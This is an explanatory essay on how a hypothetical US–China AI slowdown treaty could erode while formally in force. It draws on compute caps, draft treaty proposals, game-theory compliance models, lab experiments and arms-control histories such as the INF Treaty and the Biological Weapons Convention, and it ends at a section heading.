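# How International AI Agreements Could Weaken Without Being Abandoned

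## What an AI slowdown agreement would contain and what counts as erosion

In a slowdown agreement, states agree to limit the pace or level of frontier AI development, which can include pausing it temporarily. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Supporters of a slowdown fear that companies or governments will build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. They want states to agree on limits because a country that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. As of December 2026, no binding international limit on frontier AI is in force, although the United States and China held talks on AI during the year.

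If states sign such an agreement, it could fail openly, with a party withdrawing. It could also erode, meaning that it gradually stops restraining its parties while remaining formally in force, possibly for years.

### What the agreement would restrict and who would check

Compute, the chips and computing work that developers use to train and run AI systems, is the easiest thing to limit. A frontier training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, usually in large data centres whose buildings and electricity demand are hard to hide. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP forbids any training run that needs more than a trillion trillion steps.

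Chip stocks also matter, because a party with a large reserve of AI chips could start a forbidden training run whenever it chose. Limiting stocks or chip production would make such a run take longer to prepare. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, could quickly produce better training methods that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. A cap based only on the number of operations would not account for this gain.

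Verification means collecting and assessing evidence on whether parties keep their obligations. Governments would declare their large data centres, the chips inside them and any training run near the threshold. Inspectors from the other parties, or from a joint body, would check that the chips do what their owners declared. They would also need to look for undeclared chips, using sales records, satellite images, electricity data and whistleblowers. Verification would not cover phones and laptops. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that an AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 costs about $40,000, and that hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute because latency and memory problems waste much of their computing power.

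### Two published proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty published in November 2025 by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than some near-frontier models of 2025 had used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each party would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities, and would update its register of them every 90 days. The draft would also restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement,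 and a technical body would do the daily work. Parties could request short-notice "challenge" inspections of suspected sites, up to 20 a year in any one country. Review conferences would take place every three years, and a party that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

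In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released "AI 2040: Plan A", a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial account by Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the mechanics. The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side's auditors can enter. Progress then continues under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together, until they pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that developers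 would have to publish how they train their models. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched, with no global regulator. To deter defection, each side would put its data centres within the rival's reach, and its chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* discusses this arrangement, known as mutually assured compute destruction. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%.

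Both proposals are stronger on inspection than on disputes. Under the MIRI draft, a party that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the matter remains unresolved, the Executive Council can find a violation and then call for sanctions or the surrender of hardware. But the council acts by consensus, and the draft doesn't bar an accused member from voting. The United States or China could therefore block both a finding against itself and a challenge inspection on its own soil. The other side would be left with its own intelligence gathering and, as a last resort, "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage by cyberattack to military strikes on AI hardware.

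Plan A leaves even more unspecified. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, discusses an episode in the scenario's 2031 in which American regulators want to ban a promising Chinese training method. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout until they agree on a ban. The critic objects that the plan offers no procedure for settling such a dispute short of destroying each other's compute. A member of the Plan A team replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the status quo. Even if it would, a party that can choose only between a complaint and an extreme penalty has good reason to let a moderate violation pass, which could start the agreement's erosion.

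### Erosion, withdrawal, suspension, expiry and breakout

An agreement restrains a party to the extent that the party does less than it would have done without the agreement. Erosion is a decline in that restraint, and it can happen without a formal event such as withdrawal, suspension or expiry. A party that withdraws announces that it is leaving, as the United States did when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. A party that suspends a treaty openly stops performing some or all of its duties while the treaty stays in force. A treaty expires when its agreed term runs out.

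New START, the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, capped deployed strategic forces at 1,550 warheads and 700 delivery systems, according to Tufts Now (2026), and it let each side inspect the other on site. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and refused inspections and data exchanges, according to the timeline in Belfer Center's *Post New START* (2026), and the treaty expired in 2026. The period between suspension and expiry is a borderline case of erosion. CISAC's *New START's Final Year* (2025) described a treaty that was still running in April 2025 without its monitoring, but the United States knew what it had lost because Russia had announced the suspension.

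A breakout is a fast move past the agreed limits, secret or open, to gain a decisive lead. The response window is the time other parties have to act after they detect a breakout and before it becomes decisive. Erosion can make a later breakout easier. A party that has quietly built up more chips than it declared needs less time to complete a breakout, so its rivals have less time to react.

### Four forms of erosion

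A fishing treaty that allows each member a hundred boats can illustrate all four kinds of erosion. In non-enforcement, parties know of or strongly suspect violations but impose no consequences. For example, patrols photograph 130 boats from one member, and nobody penalises that member. In hollow compliance, parties meet the letter of a rule, or appear to, while defeating its aim, as when a member keeps to a hundred boats but builds each one twice as large. A harmful amendment is a change, waiver, exemption or reinterpretation that lawfully weakens what the agreement was made to do. The members might, for instance, vote to stop counting any boat that carries a scientist. In technological drift, a rule stays the same but restrains less because technology improves, as when new sonar doubles every boat's catch.

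Amendments are the hardest of these to classify because many of them do no harm. Plan A's ceiling rises by design, and the MIRI draft describes an eventual end to its restrictions, after researchers have spent years solving alignment problems (roughly, how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend). Raising a limit serves the agreement's purpose if the parties do it because safety evidence has improved, but defeats that purpose if they do it because companies complained of lost revenue. The legal text could be identical in both cases, so an observer has to know why the parties made the change and what the science supported at the time.

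### A hypothetical agreement

A simple invented agreement makes the four forms easier to compare. Its figures are illustrative, and its terms are these:

- The main parties are two states, X and Y, which between them host nearly all frontier AI developers. Other states may join.
- No training run may use more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Each party declares every data centre with more computing power than 1,000 H100 chips.
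- Each party may inspect 12 sites a year in the other's territory.
- A joint commission, with equal numbers from X and Y, interprets the rules, grants exemptions and hears disputes. It acts by consensus.
- The parties review the agreement every two years.

The agreement does not restrict research into better training methods. It also has no snapback, a rule that restores penalties automatically unless parties vote to stop them. A party that finds a violation must persuade the commission or decide for itself how to respond.

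Suppose in the second year inspectors from X find electricity records at one of Y's data centres that fit a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the cap. Y's members on the commission say the power went to serving ordinary customers. X does not believe them, but it does not pursue the complaint because it is negotiating a trade deal with Y. This is non-enforcement, and it happens even though verification worked.

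Hollow compliance would leave a cleaner record. Suppose a developer in Y trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then logs further training of that model as a "new" run of the same size. After four runs, including the first, the model's training has used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but every run in the log is below the cap. To prevent such tricks, Scher and colleagues' draft sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model. It also forbids parties to split up chip clusters or move chips between sites to escape monitoring.

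A harmful amendment can be made openly. The commission could exempt medical models from the cap, and developers in both countries could then use the exemption to train general-purpose systems on data that includes a lot of medical material. The MIRI draft has a similar opening, because its technical body may authorise runs above the cap for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities it considers safe. The draft requires oversight of those runs and gives each council member a veto. These safeguards protect against one party trying to widen the exemption, but they help little if both parties want this.

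Technological drift can weaken the agreement without anyone deciding to weaken it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that rate held, by the first review after two years, a training run at the cap would produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at signing. By the second review, a run at the cap would match one 81 times as large at signing. Even if X and Y had honoured every clause, the cap would permit systems far more capable than those it was written to prevent.

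One form of erosion can also lead to another. Once better methods have made the cap loose, X may propose a lower one at the review. Y, whose companies now depend on the looser limit, may offer a lower cap with wide exemptions, which would make the agreement look stricter but might restrain less.

### Whether erosion is worse than open collapse

The open collapse of an agreement does serious harm. The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft told Tufts Now that if New START collapsed and transparency with it, each side would have to rely more on intelligence estimates and worst-case planning. An AI race that resumed after a slowdown could also run faster than the earlier one, since the world would by then have more compute.

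But a government that plans for the worst is at least preparing. Under an eroded agreement, X might keep its own developers below the cap, assign few intelligence officers to watching Y's data centres and postpone its defences, because it counts on a protection that no longer exists. It would discover the mistake late, perhaps after Y had begun a breakout. Because a lead of months in AI might be decisive, that delay could do more harm than an open collapse of the agreement.

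The argument for preferring erosion to expiry is that a weakened agreement is easier to repair. It still has its registers, trained inspectors and a commission that meets, so X and Y can close a loophole without rebuilding them first. After an agreement expires, the parties must agree again even to modest exchanges. When New START ended, IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict and cooperation, suggested that the United States and Russia agree on a short list of missile notifications and twice-yearly data exchanges, both of which the treaty had routinely provided.

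Which consideration matters more depends largely on who knows about the erosion. If both parties can see that the cap has become loose, they can tighten it, or at least stop relying on it. Erosion is dangerous when one party conceals it from the other, and the danger grows as the response window shortens.

How often agreements decline in this way is an open question, and the design of Plan A depends on the answer. Alexander's main reason for not going too slowly is the risk that the deal falls apart. His precedents are the START treaties, which lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which "barely made it two years". He concludes that the parties should finish what they want to do within a decade or two. However, both precedents ended in public, and their end dates do not show how much the agreements still restrained the parties beforehand. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: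 Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after the scenario, lists the base rates of "deal decline" among the details the project did not have the chance to work out fully. It asks for research on how an AI deal would differ from historical agreements and what could make its decline less likely.

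## Models and experiments on why parties let an agreement weaken

Most research on how states keep agreements starts from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observes that the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simple model, has largely shaped work on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both comply. Neither has a reason to comply if they play only once, but if they expect to play many times, each can make its future cooperation depend on what the other does today.

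### When compliance pays

In this account, a party complies as long as the loss it expects from detection and punishment exceeds what it would gain by cheating:

p × q × L > G

- G is the gain from cheating, compared with complying.
- p is the probability that the others detect the violation.
- q is the probability that they respond once they have detected it.
- L is the loss that their response inflicts.

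In a repeated game, L consists mostly of lost cooperation. Suppose a party gains c more each year from the agreement than it would from a race, and the others respond to a violation by racing for T years. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the party values a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now. Then L = c × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ). If c is 3, δ is 0.9 and the punishment never ends, L is 27. If G is 8, p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, the expected loss p × q × L is 10.8, which exceeds G, so the party complies.

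If the other parties grow reluctant to respond and q falls to 0.25, the expected loss drops to about 3.4 and cheating becomes worthwhile, even though the treaty text and the quality of inspection haven't changed. Every violation that the parties ignore makes further violations more likely, because it gives the next violator a reason to lower its estimate of q. Impatience has a similar effect. If δ is 0.5, L is only 3, and even certain detection followed by a certain response would not deter a party that stood to gain 8. A government might discount later years of cooperation that heavily if it expected an AI lead to settle its rivalry permanently.

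In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models when two countries would keep to an AI pause. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If the waiting country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Cheating is therefore worth no more than complying once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

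That requirement is modest, but it concerns only the incentive to cheat. As Gan points out, a country that tried a breakout anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. Better monitoring costs more, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. On Gan's figures, with a 12-month response window, spending that whole gain would still leave a breakout with about a 51% chance of success. The agreement therefore depends on each government calculating roughly as the other expects. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. Deterrence also requires a higher detection rate if the response window shrinks during the pause.

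In Gan's example, the threat to respond is credible because restarting (1.0) is better than waiting (0.6). But a breakout is a large violation, and responding to a small one can easily hurt the responding party more than the violation does.

### Violation in small steps

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Thomas Schelling imagines a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling calls these "salami tactics". States use them by probing a commitment with an act they can pass off as an accident, then repeating it on a larger scale if nobody objects.

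Suppose each violation does the injured party 3 units of harm, and responding would do it 10. No single violation justifies a response, but twenty violations do 60 units of harm. The result depends on how the injured party counts the harm. The table assumes that a response stops all further violations.

| What the injured party counts | When it responds | Harm suffered | Cost of responding | Total loss |
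|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | Never | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| The running total, with a limit of 10 | At step 4 | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| The harm still to come | At step 1 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

If the violator knows that the other side keeps a running total of the harm and will act on it, the violator tracks the total too and stops after the third step. The harm is then 9 instead of 60, and the other side does not need to respond.

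The tally is hard to make believable. At the fourth step, the injured party may reason that the earlier 9 is already lost and that responding means giving up 10 over a loss of only 3. Future losses are a better reason to act, but only if the party believes that a response will prevent at least four more steps, and a violator will insist that each step is the last. A party that fixes its limit in advance, preferably in public, will find it harder to reconsider when the limit is reached.

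Schelling suggests another remedy, a reputation for sometimes reacting when there is no need to. If each step has a one-in-five chance of drawing a response, a violator has about a 1% chance of completing twenty steps unanswered. That might deter a cautious government, but unpredictable responses between nuclear powers are dangerous.

In the hypothetical agreement between X and Y, Y's developers might exceed the cap of 10²⁵ FLOP by 10%, then make each later run 10% larger than the last. The twentieth run would use 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though no run would look very different from the one before. In *Salami Tactics*, the political scientist Richard Maass (2021) argues that such tactics work best for expansionist states when retaliation would be costly, when the other side is unlikely to reverse the gain, when each step is easy to take and when the violator can calm fears about what it will do next.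 AI fits the condition about reversal well because a trained model is a file, and once Y has copied it, X has no sure way of making Y give it up.

States have probably tested treaties this way. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, required each country to place early-warning radars on the edge of its territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. According to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), some observers thought this lack of reaction contributed to the later choice of a site some 700 kilometres inside the border, although people could only speculate about the intention behind the earlier radars.

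### Managers and enforcers

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes did not think that such testing was typical. Their article is a founding statement of the managerial school, which holds that states generally try to keep their treaties and that willful violation is rare. Officials follow rules out of bureaucratic routine, without reconsidering each time whether compliance serves the state's interests, and long negotiations tend to produce terms that the parties can accept. When a state falls short, Chayes and Chayes usually suspect ambiguous language, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or the time that large social and economic changes take. They recommend clearer rules, technical help, openness and discussion, and they regard sanctions as costly and of doubtful effect.

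Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance. American drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit on interstate highways, and the police leave them alone. They think a treaty can likewise survive many breaches, unless violations reach a critical mass or a major party commits an especially flagrant one. They admit that nobody can prove a general tendency to comply, but adopt it as a working assumption because it directs attention to the methods officials use.

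In the enforcement school's reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that compliance is high and punishment rare because most treaties ask for little more than the parties would have done anyway. For example, SALT II, an American–Soviet arms agreement of 1979, allowed the two sides' nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. They compare states to school orchestras that rehearse less but make no more mistakes at concerts because they have switched to easier pieces. A board member who wants to cut music budgets could count the mistakes and wrongly conclude that rehearsals are useless.

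Downs and his co-authors measure the "depth" of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each is tempted to cheat on any agreed reduction. A punishment lasting two periods can support a 5% cut. As the cuts deepen, the temptation grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even a punishment that never ends can support a cut of no more than 37.19%. To deter cheating, a punishment must make the violator lose at least as much as it gained, regardless of how much the victim was harmed.

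Both schools cite the same success as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international limits on the oil that tankers discharged at sea achieved little. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and nearly all owners complied, despite the expense. Managerial writers attribute this compliance to how easily inspectors could check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The rule probably needed both easy inspection and the threat of detention, since detention is useful only if inspectors can tell which ships to detain.

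Arms control is a harder case for the enforcement school. The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, cut conventional forces in Europe and reduced strategic arsenals around the end of the Cold War were demanding but had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and his co-authors answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so some of the reductions might have happened without the treaties. They may be right, but this defence makes their theory difficult to refute, because whenever states keep a demanding treaty without threats, someone can say that it was not demanding after all.

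The two schools expect erosion to have different causes. On the managerial view, circumstances change, more activities fall outside the rules, and parties argue about definitions or file late reports. They can usually repair the agreement by reinterpreting the rules and helping parties that struggle to comply. On the enforcement view, erosion starts when the gain from cheating comes to exceed the punishment. Some parties then cheat, while others foresee the trouble and bargain for looser terms. If the terms are loosened, compliance may stay perfect or even rise as the agreement weakens. Chayes and Chayes themselves note that members of the whaling convention kept fully to its quotas, yet the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

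A slowdown agreement would be deep, since it would stop companies and governments from doing what they are now spending vast sums to do. Its main parties would also be rich states with few frontier developers to supervise, so incapacity would be a poor excuse for a secret training run at four times the cap. The enforcement school is more persuasive about violations like this. But X and Y would also disagree in good faith, for instance about when further training becomes a new run, and threats would not settle those disagreements. Some cases would be hard to classify, because a deliberate violator will try to present its cheating as a disagreement over definitions.

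### Why a party may hide another's violation

The inequality treats detection and response as separate events, and a government that detects a breach may keep the evidence to itself. Carnegie and Carson (2017), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to reveal intelligence about violations but fear exposing how they collected it. If X learned of Y's illegal training run from an engineer inside the data centre, publishing the details could get the engineer killed and leave X without its source. Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international institution that can receive such intelligence and keep it secret. The hypothetical agreement has no such body. Y supplies half the members of its joint commission, so any evidence X submitted there would reach Y.

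A government may also keep quiet to protect the agreement. Suppose a third state, Z, has joined, and only X knows that Y is cheating. If publicity would force Y to stop, X should publish. If Y would carry on regardless, publicity may lead Z to cheat too, either because Z now feels threatened by Y or because it concludes that violations are common and carry little shame. X then does better to conceal what it knows, provided Z would otherwise comply. Declassified American documents on nuclear proliferation show officials reasoning this way. They concealed other countries' nuclear progress when they thought it irreversible and likely to set off further violations, and otherwise shared what they knew to organise pressure. The drawback is that once states suspect the best-informed party of hiding violations, its silence no longer reassures them.

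The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, offers a less flattering explanation. It argues that Washington typically puts the arms control process first, so it is reluctant to call out violations and act on them, and it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this reluctance from the concealment that protects an agreement. In both cases, X can have excellent intelligence, and therefore a high p, while q is close to zero and the public record shows no violations.

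### Inspection as a threat to security

More inspection raises the chance of detection and produces evidence that a party can use openly, but states often refuse it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspectors who check for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the site or how weak its owner is. An agreement must therefore allow enough access to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side a large military advantage, and sometimes no level of access does both.

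Their model begins with an agreement that has no inspections, in which one state might arm secretly and the other relies on its own intelligence. The agreement can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the agreement creates compared with a breakdown. W is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had its new weapons, V is what it would get if the other side caught and punished it, k is the cost of arming, and δ is again the discount factor. The left side is the reward the arming state risks losing, weighted by the chance that the other side discovers its cheating. The right side is its expected gain.

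Inspections are attractive because they make cheating more likely to come to light. If λ is 0.1 and spies and satellites detect an unfinished attempt 20% of the time, the chance that cheating comes to light in a given period is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 28%. If inspectors raise the detection rate to 70%, the chance rises to 73%, so the state stands to lose more than two and a half times as much. But inspections can also improve the other side's prospects in a war, perhaps so much that that side breaks the agreement to exploit its advantage.

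Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three settings. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general arms limits without them. The powers still limited large warships, which their spies could count without inspectors. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

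The Iraqi case matters for erosion because a party that restricts inspections may still be complying. Suppose Y admits inspectors freely for three years, then starts to refuse some visits or close off parts of its data centres. It may be hiding a training run, or it may fear that inspectors are stealing its methods and noting where a missile would do the most damage. X may wreck an agreement that Y was keeping if it treats every refusal as cheating, but if it accepts the refusals, its chance of detecting a real violation falls with each one. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring consumes, not this security risk, so the room for an agreement may be narrower than the model suggests.

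The problem should affect some AI limits less than others. Large data centres, like the warships, are hard to hide, but finding out what the chips inside are computing requires much closer access. Verification might therefore last longer for a ceiling on the size or number of data centres than for a cap on training runs, though the ceiling would be a cruder restraint.

### Laboratory experiments

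Experiments can test parts of this theory on real people. The best known on punishment is Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). Students played in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 to every member, so it earned the group 1.6 but left the contributor 0.6 worse off than keeping it. The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which, after seeing everyone's contribution, they could pay to reduce another member's earnings.

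When groups changed in every round, players contributed an average of 19% of their tokens without punishment and 58% with it. When groups stayed together, the averages were 38% and 85%. Without punishment, contributions fell towards the end, roughly as the enforcement school would predict for an agreement without penalties. Players punished even when they would not meet the same group again, so people sometimes respond to a violation even when doing so leaves them worse off.

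The conditions, however, favored enforcement far more than those X would face. Every player saw exactly what the others had contributed, so detection was certain. The experimenters also hid players' identities from round to round, which made it difficult for a punished player to take revenge. If X punished Y, Y would know who was responsible and could retaliate.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a softer method in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Under pledge and review, which the 2015 Paris climate agreement uses, countries choose their own commitments and then comment on one another's. In the experiment, groups proposed a collective target, and members pledged contributions towards it and then decided how much to give. Review led people to announce higher targets and pledges but did little to raise their contributions. A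 slowdown agreement that relied on published promises and peer review could therefore look more ambitious after each meeting while restraining developers no more than before. The result counts somewhat against the managerial school, although the game left out the technical help and bureaucratic habits on which that school relies.

Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009) reports four laboratory studies in which participants played auditors who approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in jars of coins. Participants were more likely to accept inflated estimates that had risen gradually over many rounds than estimates that had jumped all at once. The researchers attributed at least part of the difference to a failure to notice the slow change. In Schelling's account, the injured party sees each step and decides that it is not worth a fight.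 These studies suggest that a watchdog may also fail to notice the change if it compares each case only with the last.

Students are imperfect stand-ins for states, and the differences could bias the results in either direction. An intelligence agency keeps records and can compare this year's training runs with those of five years ago, so it should notice gradual change better than a student in the penny-jar experiment. But a student who punishes a free rider acts on his own anger and spends his own money, while a government has to persuade several ministries, and perhaps allies and a legislature, some of which will have reasons to let the matter drop. Downs and colleagues observe that political leaders sometimes gain from tolerating breaches of trade rules because domestic industries reward them for it. The experiments are good evidence that penalties and slow change affect behaviour, but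 the percentages should not be applied to governments.

### War games of AI agreements

War games, in which people play governments or companies in an imagined crisis, come closer to the subject, but little has been published about war games of AI agreements. In an online debate with supporters of a longer shutdown, one advocate of Plan A wrote that their group had played a number of games featuring such a regime and that it "often breaks down". The advocate also thought that some measures could make the regime harder to leave. The remark does not include the number of games, the rules or the players' backgrounds, so readers cannot turn "often" into a probability.

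Even a full record of a war game would need careful interpretation. Experts or former officials may understand a government's options better than students do, but they do not bear the consequences of a wrong decision, and they know that the game will soon end. In a repeated game, a known ending weakens cooperation because a party in the last round has no future benefits to lose. War games also compress years into hours, so they are better suited to studying a dramatic withdrawal than a slow loss of restraint. To study erosion, an organiser could let one team weaken the agreement quietly and regularly ask the other how much protection it thought it still had.

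## Case histories of violations that went unpunished

Students and war-gamers risk little when they punish a violator, but a government may start a trade war or an arms race, or lose a treaty it still values. In four cases since the 1970s, governments knew or strongly suspected that a state was breaking an international rule, yet the violator went largely or entirely unpunished for years. Governments held back for different reasons, some of which are more likely than others to apply to an AI agreement.

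### The INF Treaty and the 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, each side could inspect only listed sites in the other's territory, at short notice. The ban was indefinite, but the inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided, and each side then depended on its satellites and other intelligence.

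Russia probably began developing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, by the mid-2000s. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) describes how Russia disguised the tests. The treaty let a party test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

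| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins flight tests |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration tells members of Congress about its concerns |
| May 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| January 2014 | They brief NATO allies |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| November 2016 | The treaty's Special Verification Commission discusses the dispute without progress |
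| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile |
| December 2017 | The United States announces economic measures against companies behind the missile and starts research on one of its own |
| February 2019 | The United States suspends the treaty and gives notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspends it too |
| August 2019 | The American withdrawal takes effect |

Uncertainty explains part of the delay before 2014. A cruise missile can turn in flight and land well short of its maximum range, so it is hard to tell from a few tests how far it can fly. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States knew of the tests in 2008 but learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. Two senators suspected that the administration had kept quiet to protect the ratification of New START. The public record does not rule out either explanation.

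Uncertainty in Washington cannot explain why the violation went unpunished after 2014. The Special Verification Commission could discuss complaints, but it could not rule against a party that denied them, and Russia denied them all. When the United States published the missile's Russian name, 9M729, in late 2017, Russia admitted that the missile existed but said its range was less than 480 kilometres. Russia also accused the United States of violations, such as deploying missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia offered to put the 9M729 on display, but American officials refused the offer because a display would not show the missile's range.

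That left the United States to act alone, and its options were unattractive. Withdrawal would free Russia from the treaty, and new American missiles would need European countries to host them, some of which had faced huge protests over such weapons in the 1980s. The breach also seemed small enough to tolerate for another year. James Mattis, soon to be defence secretary, told senators in early 2017 that it gave Russia no "significant military advantage", although he warned that letting it stand could erode other arms control agreements.

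Meanwhile, Russia's missile went from testing to deployment. In 2014 Russia could have returned to compliance by cancelling a test programme, but by late 2018 it would have had to destroy the missiles of several battalions. Coats said Russia had aimed to keep the United States constrained while quietly building up an illegal force. According to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post in February 2026, Russia fired the missile at Ukraine 23 times between August and October 2025. Ukrainian prosecutors said one of those missiles flew more than 1,200 kilometres and killed five civilians near Lviv.

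An earlier response might not have prevented any of this. In 2007 Sergei Ivanov, a former Russian defence minister, had told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so it could deploy such missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. But if Russia was determined to have the missile, the United States gained little by waiting, and for several years it kept to the ban while Russia broke it.

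### The Biological Weapons Convention

The INF Treaty began with inspections, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes it as relying on consultation and on what states choose to report about themselves. A party can also complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto as a permanent member.

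The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory but had no right to visit the site. Through the 1980s they accused Moscow of breaking the convention. Researchers who visited the city in the early 1990s found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

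The evidence became much stronger in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described a programme far larger than Western agencies had imagined. The American and British governments still pressed Mikhail Gorbachev only in private, partly because they did not want to weaken a Soviet leader who was cooperating on Germany and on nuclear arms. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included Russia's military laboratories.

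Diplomats spent the second half of the 1990s drafting rules for declaring and visiting biological facilities. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Wasil and colleagues attribute the decision to concern that inspectors might learn the trade secrets of American drug and biotechnology companies. American officials also doubted that visits would catch a determined cheat. Their doubt was reasonable, because the same fermenters can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can clean them before inspectors arrive. Supporters of the new rules thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier.

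Because the attempt failed, the convention still has no inspectors. In recent years the State Department has reported that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme. Russia denies it, which leaves the two governments in much the same position as in 1980, when the Soviet Union denied American accusations over Sverdlovsk.

### The World Trade Organization's empty court

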